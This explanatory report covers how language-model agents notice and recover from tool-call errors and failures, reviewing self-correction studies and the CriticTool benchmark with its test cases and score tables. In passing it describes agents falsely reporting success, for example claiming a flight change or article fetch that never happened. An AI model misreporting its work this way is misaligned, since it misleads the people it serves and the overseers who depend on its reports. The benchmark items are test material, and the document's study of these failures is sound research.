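# Can Language Models Notice and Recover from Their Own Tool-Calling Errors? The Tests and Their Results

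## Tool calls, the ways they fail, and what counts as recovery

Tool calling, also known as function calling, is how a language model gets other software to do something, such as look up a record, run a program or send an email. A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. Software outside the model executes the request and returns the result as text. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next.

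Tool calls fail in two broad ways. The model can write a bad call, for instance by naming a tool that does not exist, or a valid call can fail because of an outside problem, such as a server being down. In both cases the model has to notice the error and respond sensibly, which may mean fixing the call, trying again, or giving up and telling the user. To interpret tests of this ability, readers need to know which kind of error each test used and which response it counted as correct. Trying again, for example, fixes some errors but is useless or harmful after others.

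### The agent loop

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service agent, and a customer asks it to move her trip on reservation ZFA04Y from 10 December to flight HAT001 on 12 December 2026, still in economy.

At the start of the conversation the model receives a list of tools with a description of each. The one it needs is `update_reservation_flights`, and *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reproduces a description of it. The tool updates the flights or the cabin class of a reservation. Its arguments include `reservation_id`, a code such as ZFA04Y; `cabin`, which must be `basic_economy`, `economy` or `business`; and `flights`, a list in which every entry has a flight number and a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD. Leaving payment aside, the right call is this:

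```
update_reservation_flights(
    reservation_id = "ZFA04Y",
    cabin = "economy",
    flights = [{"flight_number": "HAT001", "date": "2026-12-12"}]
)
```

The model cannot run the call itself. The harness, the software around the model, executes the call and puts the result into the conversation. *Handle tool calls*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the exchange. The model's reply contains a block with an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. The developer's code reads the block, runs the tool, and sends a new message with the result and the same identifier, which links the result to its call. In the flight-change example, the result is the updated reservation record, which now lists HAT001 on 12 December. The model then reads the conversation again, including the result, and decides what to do next, which here is to tell the customer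 that her flight has changed. The ordered record of messages, calls and results from one run is called a trajectory.

A failed call goes through the same loop. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. The harness can flag the result as an error (Anthropic's format has an `is_error` field), but the loop doesn't stop or repair anything. Some harnesses have their own retry logic. Without it, recovery depends on what the model writes after reading the error text.

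### Errors by the model and failures of the tool

A model error is a wrong call that the model itself makes. The usual classification has four kinds, based on the error patterns that *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) collected from existing benchmarks. The agent may pick the wrong tool, such as `cancel_reservation`. It may invent a tool that is not on its list, such as `change_flight`. It may leave out a required argument or get an argument's name wrong, sending `booking_id` where the tool expects `reservation_id`. Or it may get an argument's value wrong, sending 2026-12-21 instead of 2026-12-12.

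*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) records real errors much like these. One model had to find jokes about food but requested the category "workplace". Another had to find horror films released between 1970 and 2020, and sent arguments named `releasestart` and `releaseend` to a tool whose arguments are `startyear` and `endyear`. The paper's seven error patterns also include wrong argument types (the text "True" instead of the logical value), malformed output, pointless repeats of the same call, and too few calls. Too few calls was the most common pattern among the models of that time, and some GPT models answered the first of several questions in a request and then stopped. Such omissions make recovery harder to study because the trajectory contains no bad call for the agent to notice.

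The four kinds of error differ in whether a server can catch them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a published standard for connecting language models to outside software, requires servers to validate all tool inputs. This validation will catch `change_flight`, because no such tool exists, and it can catch a missing `reservation_id`, because the tool's description marks that argument as required. It can't catch 21 December, because the date is valid, HAT001 may well fly on it, and only the customer's message shows that it is wrong. A call to `cancel_reservation` with a valid code will also run. Validation therefore tends to catch the harmless mistakes and miss the ones that lose the customer her seat.

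A tool failure occurs when a correct call fails, or returns something false, for a reason outside the model. The airline's server may be down, the agent's account may lack permission to edit the reservation, or the database may return an out-of-date record. A borderline case is when the last seat on HAT001 sells while the agent is talking to the customer. The tool works as designed, and the call was correct given the information the agent had. Treating this as a tool failure makes the most sense, because rewording the call will not help.

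### The correct next action

How an agent should respond to a tool failure depends largely on whether the failure is explicit or silent, and whether it is transient or permanent. An explicit failure returns an error message, while a silent failure returns a result that looks normal but is wrong, or reports success for a call that had no effect. Retrying can resolve a transient failure but not a permanent one. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these distinctions into four types. The table below lists the model errors first, then uses the reservation example to show each of the four types.

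| Case | What the agent receives | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool: `change_flight` | An "unknown tool" error | Call `update_reservation_flights` |
| Wrong argument name: `booking_id` | An error that names the missing `reservation_id` | Send the same call with the right name |
| Wrong value that the tool rejects: a date in the past | An error about the date | Take the date from the customer's message and call again |
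| Wrong value that the tool accepts: 21 December | A normal-looking record for 21 December | Compare the record with the request, tell the customer, and put the date right if the airline's rules allow it |
| Wrong tool: `cancel_reservation` | A confirmation of the cancellation | Tell the customer at once, and rebook only with her agreement |
| Explicit, transient failure | "Service unavailable" (HTTP 503) | Try the same call again, a limited number of times |
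| Explicit, permanent failure | "Permission denied" (HTTP 403) | Use another authorised route if there is one, otherwise stop and tell the customer |
| Silent, transient failure | A success message, but the record still shows 10 December; a second attempt works | Read the record back, repeat the change, and read it back again |
| Silent, permanent failure | A success message every time, and a record that never changes | Stop, tell the customer that the change has not gone through, and pass her to a person |

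The rows with an explicit message are easier, and Woo and colleagues give a short rule for them. The model should repeat the call if the error is temporary, change the call if the message identifies what to change, and stop and tell the user if neither would help. They put errors with no single right response, such as a missing file, in a fourth class. "Reservation not found" would belong there, because the model or the customer may have mistyped the code, or the database may be wrong. The model should first compare its call with the customer's message and, if the two match, ask her to check the code.

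Silent failures are harder because nothing in the result indicates an error. The agent has to compare the result with what the customer wanted, or check it with another tool. It can also learn whether the failure is transient only by calling the tool again.

The advice to retry has an exception when a call times out, because, as Woo and colleagues note, a timeout does not establish that the operation failed. If the call to change the flight times out, the airline may have already changed the flight and charged a fee, and a second call could charge the fee again. The agent should first read the reservation to see which flight is on it. Tool designers can help by labelling their tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes optional labels that mark whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, and whether repeating the call with the same arguments is safe. By default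 an unlabelled tool counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, and a harness must not trust them unless they come from a server that it trusts.

Stopping should count as much as the other responses. If the agent's account lacks permission to edit the reservation, rewording the call won't help, and repeated attempts waste the customer's time. Falsely claiming success is worse, because she may turn up at the airport on the wrong day. The agent should tell her plainly that the flight has not changed, why, and what she can do next. A test that rewards only completed tasks would mark this answer as a failure.

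### Detection, critique, correction and recovery

Four terms describe how far an agent gets in handling an error or failure. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Critique is stating what is wrong. Correction is replacing the wrong call with a right one. Recovery is responding in the right way, whether that is a repair, a retry, another route, or stopping and telling the user.

Detection, critique and correction don't always occur together. An agent that sent `booking_id` and got an error back may use `reservation_id` in its next call without ever remarking on the change, which is correction without critique. Another agent may read the record for 21 December, write that the date should have been the 12th, and then send 2026-12-21 again, in which case its critique is accurate but it hasn't corrected the error. An agent may also sense that the record looks odd, be unable to say why,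 and ask the customer to confirm her dates. That is a reasonable thing to do, but it shows only detection.

An agent can also succeed by luck. For example, suppose the server returns "service unavailable", but the agent wrongly concludes that it used a bad date format and rewrites the date in another format that the tool also accepts. By then the server is back up, so the call succeeds. Judged by the outcome, the agent recovered, but its diagnosis was wrong, and rewriting the date would not have helped if the server had stayed down.

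An agent can also correct its call without recovering from the error. If the agent cancelled the reservation by mistake and then sends a correct `update_reservation_flights` call, there may be no reservation left to update.

### Why a tool error differs from an error in text

A model that makes an arithmetic mistake in a written answer has to find it without outside feedback, by rereading its work with the same abilities that produced the mistake. After a bad tool call, the outside system often returns a message, which may contain most of the information needed to fix the call. One example error in the Model Context Protocol specification states that the departure date must be in the future and gives the current date. A model that fixes its call after reading this has shown that it can understand and follow an error message, which is useful but easier than noticing the wrong date unprompted.

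The developers of the harness, the software around the model, decide whether the model sees the error message. The Model Context Protocol specification sorts errors into two classes. Tool execution errors include failed services, invalid dates and broken business rules, and the harness should pass them to the model so that it can correct itself. Protocol errors include unknown tools and malformed requests, and the harness may pass these on or withhold them. An accepted proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, moved rejected arguments into the first class on the grounds that models can learn from the message and retry. The protocol's own Python library treats even an unknown tool as a tool execution error. Its documentation explains that "the model chose the call", so the model should get the message and another try. An agent that invents `change_flight`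 may therefore get a helpful correction under one harness and no explanation under another. If it recovers only under the first, the difference comes from the harness and is weak evidence about the model.

The other difference is that a tool call can have side effects, which are lasting changes in the outside system. A model can follow a wrong sentence with a correct one, but a wrong call may already have spent money. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) includes part of a trajectory much like the example above. The agent lists the new flights, an extra checked bag and a total of $109 on a gift card, the customer confirms, and the flight change goes through. Then the agent makes an error on the bags. If it started the whole job over, it would submit the flight change a second time. It should instead leave the flights alone and deal with the bags, which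 requires keeping track of what it has already changed as well as what it got wrong.

### Two questions

Tests of tool-call recovery raise two questions: whether language models can notice a failed or mistaken call and respond correctly, and whether a given test can show if they did.

Evaluators rarely wait for errors to occur naturally, because natural errors come at unpredictable points and differ from model to model. They can instead use an implanted error, which is a model error that the evaluator writes into the conversation as if the tested model had made it, or an injected failure, which is a tool failure that the evaluator causes on purpose during a run. Both methods give every model the same problem, and both depend on the evaluator correctly identifying the right next action.

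A model's statement that it has moved a flight is poor evidence that it did, so many evaluators prefer state-based grading, which scores a run by the final contents of the outside system. This catches an agent that books a flight for 21 December but reports the 12th. But if an agent doesn't have permission to edit a customer's reservation, the database looks the same whether the agent tells her so or assures her that everything is arranged. A grader that reads only the database would give both responses the same score.

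## Whether models correct their own mistakes when no tool is involved

Before agents were common, researchers tested self-correction on maths problems and logic puzzles, where the model gets no error message. An agent also gets no error message when it sends the wrong date to an airline's server and the server accepts it.

### Reviewing an answer without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model revises its answer using only its own abilities. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. Most of the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

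Earlier studies had reported large gains from asking a model to review and revise its own answers, and Huang and colleagues could reproduce them. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But the earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already correct. Without the key, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% on maths and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on maths. Some drops were too small to be meaningful. With the mildest of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point, which is one question in a sample of 200.

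Some simple algebra shows why the answer key matters so much. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *p* the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and *q* the chance that it spoils a right one. The review then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*p* − *aq*

which is positive only if *p*/*q* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For GPT-4 on the maths problems *a* was 0.955, so a review had to be over 21 times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. The answer key sets *q* to zero, and then even random changes of answer can only help.

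Huang and colleagues also found unfair comparisons behind some of the reported gains. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate the answer. With nine responses per question, debate solved 83.0% of the maths problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2%. In another case, the review prompt described the task better than the original prompt did. Moving that description into the original prompt worked better than self-correction had, and adding self-correction then made the results worse.

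Their explanation was that models can't judge whether their own reasoning is correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Models generally struggled to find the mistake in model-written reasoning, even in clear-cut cases. When they were told where the mistake was and allowed to redo the work, their accuracy rose across five reasoning tasks, so the main difficulty was finding the mistake. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) suggests that models also struggle to find errors in work that isn't their own. It had models look for errors in students' solutions, and its full title reports that they failed "even when allowed to peek into the solution".

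In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues published *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of the conditions under which self-correction succeeds. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) write that when correction works in this literature, the model usually has outside help, such as the result of running its code or a tool that checks the answer, or has been trained to correct mistakes.

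### The blind spot

When a model doesn't correct a mistake, it may not know the right answer, or it may know the answer but never check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) was designed to distinguish these cases. A chat model reads a conversation as one text in which markers label each passage with a role, such as user or assistant (the model itself). Tsui placed an error in the assistant's turn and had the model continue from there, then placed the same error in the user's message and had the model reply. In one example, the error was answering 3 to 1 + 1. The model stopped without correcting the 3 in its own turn, but objected that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message.

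The blind-spot rate compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in own turn) / P(right answer | same error in user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors in user messages but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own turn, which gives a blind spot rate of 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%. If a model corrects none of the errors in user messages, Tsui sets the rate to zero.

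Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on three sets of questions and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn cut the blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the average accuracies behind these figures.

| Test set | Error in own turn | Same error in user's message | Own turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
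| School maths, errors written by GPT-4.1 (1,313) | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, errors from real model output (448) | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The effect of "Wait" is striking because the word contains no information about the problem. But it does hint that something is wrong, and in this benchmark there is always an error. The 89.3% therefore does not measure *q*, the chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one, which is how the review prompts of 2023 did harm.

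The formula also needs careful interpretation because it is a ratio. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 88.9% on the harder maths problems, but it got only 18.1% of them right even when the error was the user's, so its lack of knowledge was the bigger obstacle.

Tsui could not test most closed models, because their developers don't let outsiders write the beginning of the model's reply. Tsui could test two Claude models. Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The blind spot also appeared outside maths, averaging 62.8% on logical deduction and object-tracking puzzles drawn from Tyen and colleagues' data.

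### Errors that the model really made

Nearly all of these errors were inserted deliberately, and a model that can add 1 and 1 would not have written 3 by itself. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, had made and left uncorrected in their own output. The blind spot formula is useless for these errors because accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by definition, so any model that caught even one error in a user's message would have a blind spot of 100%. It makes more sense to measure how many of its own errors a model catches when they appear in a user's message.

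When the user presented the models' real errors, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui reasonably treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the model had the knowledge to catch, but it is far below 64.5%. Small models seem to make most of their real mistakes because they don't know better, and presenting the mistake as the user's can't help with that. The 64.5% figure is good evidence that a model can overlook an error it is able to fix but, as Tsui says, it is not an estimate of how often this happens in use.

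### The same claim under another role

Chen and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they kept the exact text of a wrong claim and changed the role under which it appeared. They inserted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into the model's recorded thoughts, kept only the tasks where the model continued without correcting it, and then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, they left the original claim in place and added a second copy before requesting the audit, either as a user message, a calculator's result, or an entry in a "memory" block of the system message. A judge model decided whether the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong in its reply.

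Repeating a model's mistaken claim often made the model much more likely to flag it. Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the logic errors in its own thoughts, but flagged 93.3% of them when a user message repeated the claim. Of 12 combinations of model and task type, each tested on 30 tasks, ten showed a significant gain under at least one role, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

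Chen and colleagues conclude that the failure is largely a product of role labels, but their controls support a weaker claim. They ran these controls only with Qwen2.5-72B on maths, where the model flagged 16.7% of errors with the audit request alone and 70.0% with the memory copy. Repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts gave only 23.3%, so repetition does not explain the gain. Wrapping the copy in neutral tags with no role gave 40.0%, and putting it in a user message gave hardly more, at 43.3%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" gave 30.0%. In this setting, most of the benefit seems to come from the word "memory" and from separating the claim from the surrounding text, and little from the role itself. User messages had a much larger effect on logic puzzles, which may be a true role effect, but Chen and colleagues did not run the same controls there.

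The results also depend on whether one counts flagged errors or correct final answers. After the plain audit request, Qwen2.5-72B had the right final answer in 76.7% of the tasks and Llama-3.3-70B in 70.0% of the maths tasks, though they had flagged only 16.7% and 0% of the errors. The models had redone the calculation without mentioning the error. The second copy brought no significant change in final answers under any role. The experiment therefore shows how to make a model report an error, which is useful if someone reads the log, but not how to make its final answers correct more often.

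Tsui's result conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence that models can't locate errors in other people's work, because Tsui scores the final answer. A model can get that right by solving the problem again, without finding the step that went wrong.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct final answers. This training encourages them to catch their own mistakes along the way. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small, and for some models it was negative, meaning they did better when the error was in their own turn.

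Qwen3-32B provides the cleanest comparison because it can run with its reasoning mode on or off. After an error in its own turn, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the model had the knowledge it needed even with reasoning off.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, was an exception, with a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. Chen and colleagues found a similar spread in explicit flagging. DeepSeek-R1 named the wrong claim in all 57 trials, whatever the role, but Qwen3-30B with reasoning on did so in only 53.3% of trials after the audit request and gained another 30 percentage points from the memory copy. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, so the 64.5%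 can't be taken as a fact about current reasoning models.

The older finding on review without outside feedback is harder to apply to reasoning models. Huang and colleagues asked models to review finished answers, while reasoning models mostly correct themselves before they commit to an answer. Success at correcting errors while reasoning does not establish that a model can correct a finished answer, which is closer to what an agent faces after it has sent a tool call.

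### Why models miss their own errors

Tsui attributes this to the training data. He counted words that typically open a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in the example answers that developers use for training. In the ordinary collections, the median answer had none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People polish the example answers they write, so a model trained on them gets few examples of mistakes followed by corrections.

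He tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contain corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, and since over 98% of the examples were not about maths, the model can't simply have learned the maths. A little of the fall comes from measuring the blind spot relative to accuracy on user errors, which dropped on two of the three test sets (from 65.2% to 55.6% on school maths). Most of the fall is real, because accuracy on the same school maths problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own turn.

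Tsui also looked inside two small models. He recorded their activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads, at the last word of the error, and averaged the difference between the two conditions:

*d* = average of (*h*<sub>own turn</sub> − *h*<sub>user's message</sub>)

Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processed its own error made it correct the error more often. At a moderate strength, Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model therefore represents whose turn the error is in, and that representation affects whether it corrects the error. Something else must also matter, because adding "Wait" works better but barely moves the activations along *d*. Tsui also notes that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position, because the model starts a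 fresh reply in the user condition but continues an existing one when the error is its own.

Chen and colleagues instead suggest that a model has learned to respond to claims that other people put to it, but has no practised way to pick out one of its own thoughts and reject it. This fits the quiet recalculation. They looked for evidence of this in the model's final layer but found nothing that predicted which errors the model would flag, so only the model's behaviour supports their account.

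Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical theory that treats an error as a small displacement of the model's internal state, which may grow or die out as the model continues writing. If *h<sub>t</sub>* is the state at step *t*, the matrix *J<sub>t</sub>* = ∂*h<sub>t</sub>*/∂*h<sub>t−1</sub>* describes how a displacement carries over from one step to the next, and the product of these matrices, *F*, describes how it carries over across the whole passage. The spectral radius ρ of *F*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether displacements can keep growing when *F* is applied repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word like "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative effect on the state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1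 + ρ). The proofs assume that each state equals the previous state plus a smooth update, that the matrices have bounded size, and that the largest eigenvalue is unique.

The theory has serious problems:

- The proof of the threshold derives that κ must be *below* (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and the theorem then asserts the opposite.
- When ρ ≥ 1 the threshold is zero or negative, so any word at all would pass it. This is precisely the range where the blind spot is supposed to occur. To explain "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95, where by their own theorem there is no blind spot to remove.
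- The first assumption describes how a transformer adds up the output of its layers at a single word. From one word to the next, information travels through attention to all the earlier words, which is a different process.
- The proof treats the model's own error as a displacement and a user's error as a piece of text. In Tsui's experiment both are pieces of text that the evaluator wrote.
- Their results don't fit together. One table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models, while the rates for the same four in another table average about 36%.

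The idea can still be tested. If it is right, ρ for Qwen3-32B should cross 1 when reasoning is turned on or off for identical problems, and also when the same error moves from the assistant's turn to the user's. Until someone independent tests this, the training-data account has much better support.

### From text to tool calls

Tyen and colleagues found that models can usually fix a mistake once they know where it is. An error message such as "Missing argument: `reservation_id`" shows where the mistake is, so research on text suggests that models will recover fairly well from explicit failures with informative messages. A bare "request failed" should help less, because the agent still has to find the mistake.

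After a silent failure, the agent is in the same position as a model rereading its own answer, or a worse one, because the tool's response can make a mistake look correct, as when a server confirms a mistaken booking for a flight on 21 December. The text experiments suggest that models don't readily accept false claims from outside their own reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model accepted a false claim from a user, a tool or a memory entry at most 3.3% of the time, compared with about 83% when the claim appeared in its own thoughts. But one sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%, and an operator who tells an agent to trust its database could have the same effect. The false claims in those tests were also about sums and puzzles that the model could work out again, whereas an agent can't work out which flight a reservation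 is on by reasoning. It can find out by making another call, a way of checking that the text models didn't have, but this helps only if the agent makes the call.

The agent loop also combines features of Tsui's two conditions. The bad call sits in the model's own turn, as in the condition where models did badly, but then a tool result arrives and the model starts a new reply, as in the condition where they did well. That alone means the 64.5% figure can't be applied to tool calls. It is also unclear whether models give text under a tool's role as much attention as a user's message. Presenting a copy of the wrong claim as a calculator result raised flagging by 73.3 points for Phi-4 on maths and by 3.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Woo and colleagues study the effect of placement directly, in simulated conversations and in recorded agent histories into which they inserted errors.

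A needless correction does more harm when tools are involved. GPT-3.5 lost marks on CommonSenseQA by changing right answers to wrong ones. An agent that needlessly revises a correct booking may move the customer to the wrong flight and charge her for the change.

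## Tests that write an error into a recorded conversation

The most controlled test of tool-call recovery starts with the record of a successful run. The evaluator replaces one correct call with an error and asks the model being tested for the next step. The evaluator knows the right answer in advance because it is the original call.

CriticTool is the main benchmark of this kind, and the usual four categories of model error come from it: wrong tool, invented tool, wrong argument name and wrong argument value. Huang and colleagues built it. They are a different group from the one that ran the 2023 experiments on self-correction in text.

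### How often models recovered on existing benchmarks

Before inserting any errors, Huang and colleagues ran four models on four existing tool-use benchmarks and measured how often a model that hit an error handled it successfully.

| Model | NESTFUL | API-Bank | T-Eval | BFCL v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 17.4% | 54.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.1% | 7.7% | 51.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.9% | 8.7% | 38.7% | 22.7% |
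| Qwen-turbo | 12.6% | 6.3% | 35.1% | 29.5% |

Some of these rates are based on very few errors. Qwen-turbo made 16 model errors on API-Bank, and recovering from just one of them would give exactly its 6.25% rate.

Some types of natural error are also rare. Of the 180 model errors GPT-4o made across the four benchmarks, it chose the wrong tool in 109, gave a wrong value in 53, invented a tool in 10 (all on NESTFUL), and got an argument's name wrong in 8. Collecting a few hundred invented tools from GPT-4o would take an enormous number of runs, so writing the errors is much less work.

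### How CriticTool builds a case

Huang and colleagues started with 733 trajectories, using 203 functions in total, from BFCL v3 (the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) and T-Eval. T-Eval is a forerunner of CriticTool in that it scores six parts of tool use separately, including review, but it does not test whether a model can critique an error. Huang and colleagues removed wrong annotations and failed calls, clarified the tool descriptions, and put everything into one format. They then cut each trajectory at a random step *k* and, in the cases that test model errors, changed the call at that step.

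GPT-4o wrote most of the errors. Huang and colleagues gave it the correct trajectory, the kind of error to produce, and three examples of that kind from the natural runs, and told it to change only the last call and keep the result plausible. They used generated errors as well as natural ones because the natural ones covered few tools and came mostly from advanced models, which don't make all the mistakes that weaker models make.

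A changed call also needs a reply from the tool. Huang and colleagues used a stored reply if one existed for the same call. Otherwise they ran the real tool, or had GPT-4o simulate it if they had no access to it. They instructed GPT-4o to check the arguments strictly and state the cause of any error explicitly. Many real servers are less helpful, so the simulated cases may make recovery look easier than it is.

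GPT-4o often wrote unsuitable errors. The published version of the paper by Huang and colleagues lists typical faults, including meaningless scenarios, trivial typos, and too many errors of the same kind, such as numbers sent as text. Automatic checks and then human reviewers removed the bad cases, leaving only 18.63%. The final set has 1,490 base cases, of which 1,316 concern model errors and 174 tool failures.

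There are also 1,250 harder cases, each of which combines two to four changes:

- an unrelated conversation before the user's request
- extra tools that the task doesn't need
- a wordier request with typos and irrelevant details
- worse tool descriptions

GPT-4o checked that these changes left the right answer intact. The unrelated conversation lowered scores the most, and the worse descriptions lowered them the least. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 70.9 on the base cases to 65.2 on the harder ones. The harder cases average only 2,387 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few pages of text, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

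### One case, from the error to the score

In one case, a user asks the agent to email the team under the title "Project Update" and then check the inbox for unread messages. The correct call to `Email.send` has the arguments `address`, `title` and `body`. The implanted error renames `body`:

```
Email.send(
    address = "team_members@example.com",
    title = "Project Update",
    content = "Dear team members..."
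)
```

The tool's response identifies `content` as an invalid parameter key. If the tested model realises that the last step contained an error, its instructions are to choose the kind of error from a list of four and redo the step. The right answer is therefore the label for a wrong argument name and a new call with `body`. The table shows how the scoring rules apply to five possible answers, assuming the email text stays the same.

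| The model's next step | Detection | Category | Tool | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the error as a wrong argument name and resends with `body` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels it as a wrong value and resends with `body` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resends with `body` and gives no label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the inbox as if the email had gone out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops and tells the user that it can't send the email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

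Huang and colleagues call the first two scores "reflect" and the last two "correct". The category score measures critique only narrowly, since the model just picks one of four labels. The instructions also prompt the model to look for errors, which an ordinary system prompt may not do.

Another weakness is that the argument score may reward wrong values. Argument names must match the reference exactly, but a text value earns partial credit based on how close its meaning is to the reference, as measured by a small language model. This makes sense for the body of an email but less so for a flight date, because "2026-12-21" looks a lot like "2026-12-12" and could earn most of the credit while putting the customer on the wrong flight.

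### False alarms on correct calls

CriticTool also includes controls without errors. In the control for the email case, the agent uses `body`, the tool reports success, and the right next step is to open the inbox. A model that labels the correct call as an error scores zero for detection. Tsui's text benchmark had no such controls.

Unfortunately, the published detection score combines false alarms and missed errors. If *e* is the share of controls, *f* the chance of a false alarm on a correct call, and *m* the chance of catching an implanted error, then

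detection = *e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*m*

If half the cases are controls, a model could score 75% by never raising a false alarm but missing half the errors, or by catching every error but also objecting to half of the correct calls. The second model might send many emails twice. Huang and colleagues report that weaker models tend to raise false alarms, but the combined score doesn't show how often.

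### Tool failures in a recording

The remaining cases contain a correct call that fails. In one, a user wants details of the first three articles on data analysis, then a list of films now in cinemas. The call for the articles returns a message that permission is denied, the site is unreachable, and the agent should try again later. The instructions let the model retry up to three times. After that, it should skip to the films or, in another version of the task, finish by reporting the problem and asking the user what to do.

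The retry score is 1 if the model's first action repeats the failed call exactly. The skip-or-finish score has three parts: whether the model ever stops repeating the call, whether it then chooses the right action, and whether that action's arguments are right.

Low retry scores are hard to interpret. The recording returns the same error every time, so no retry can succeed, and not retrying is reasonable after a "permission denied" error. The skip-or-finish score is more useful because it separates models that move on from models that keep repeating the call. Some models falsely claimed to have fetched the articles, which is worse than repeating the call.

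### Results for 14 models

None of the 14 models is newer than 2024, so the results don't show how current models would perform. In the table, the skip-or-finish column averages its three parts. The last column leaves out tool failures and is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Detection | Category | Tool | Arguments | Retry | Skip or finish | Overall | Model errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
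| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 69.7 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 21.0 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1 | 52.8 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 79.5 | 59.8 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 58.1 | 10.4 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9 | 44.2 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 28.4 | 49.8 | 58.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 83.8 | 68.1 | 78.3 | 69.1 | 50.9 | 40.2 | 58.0 | 74.6 |
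| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.6 | 55.7 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 38.2 | 34.9 | 55.8 | 76.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 56.4 | 29.2 | 73.8 | 65.2 | 31.8 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 56.1 | 29.4 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 32.3 | 42.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| GLM4-9B | 56.1 | 24.0 | 59.0 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 46.2 | 23.5 | 67.2 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| AgentLM-7B | 23.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 37.2 | 12.0 | 40.1 | 33.8 | 30.1 |
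| ToolACE-8B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
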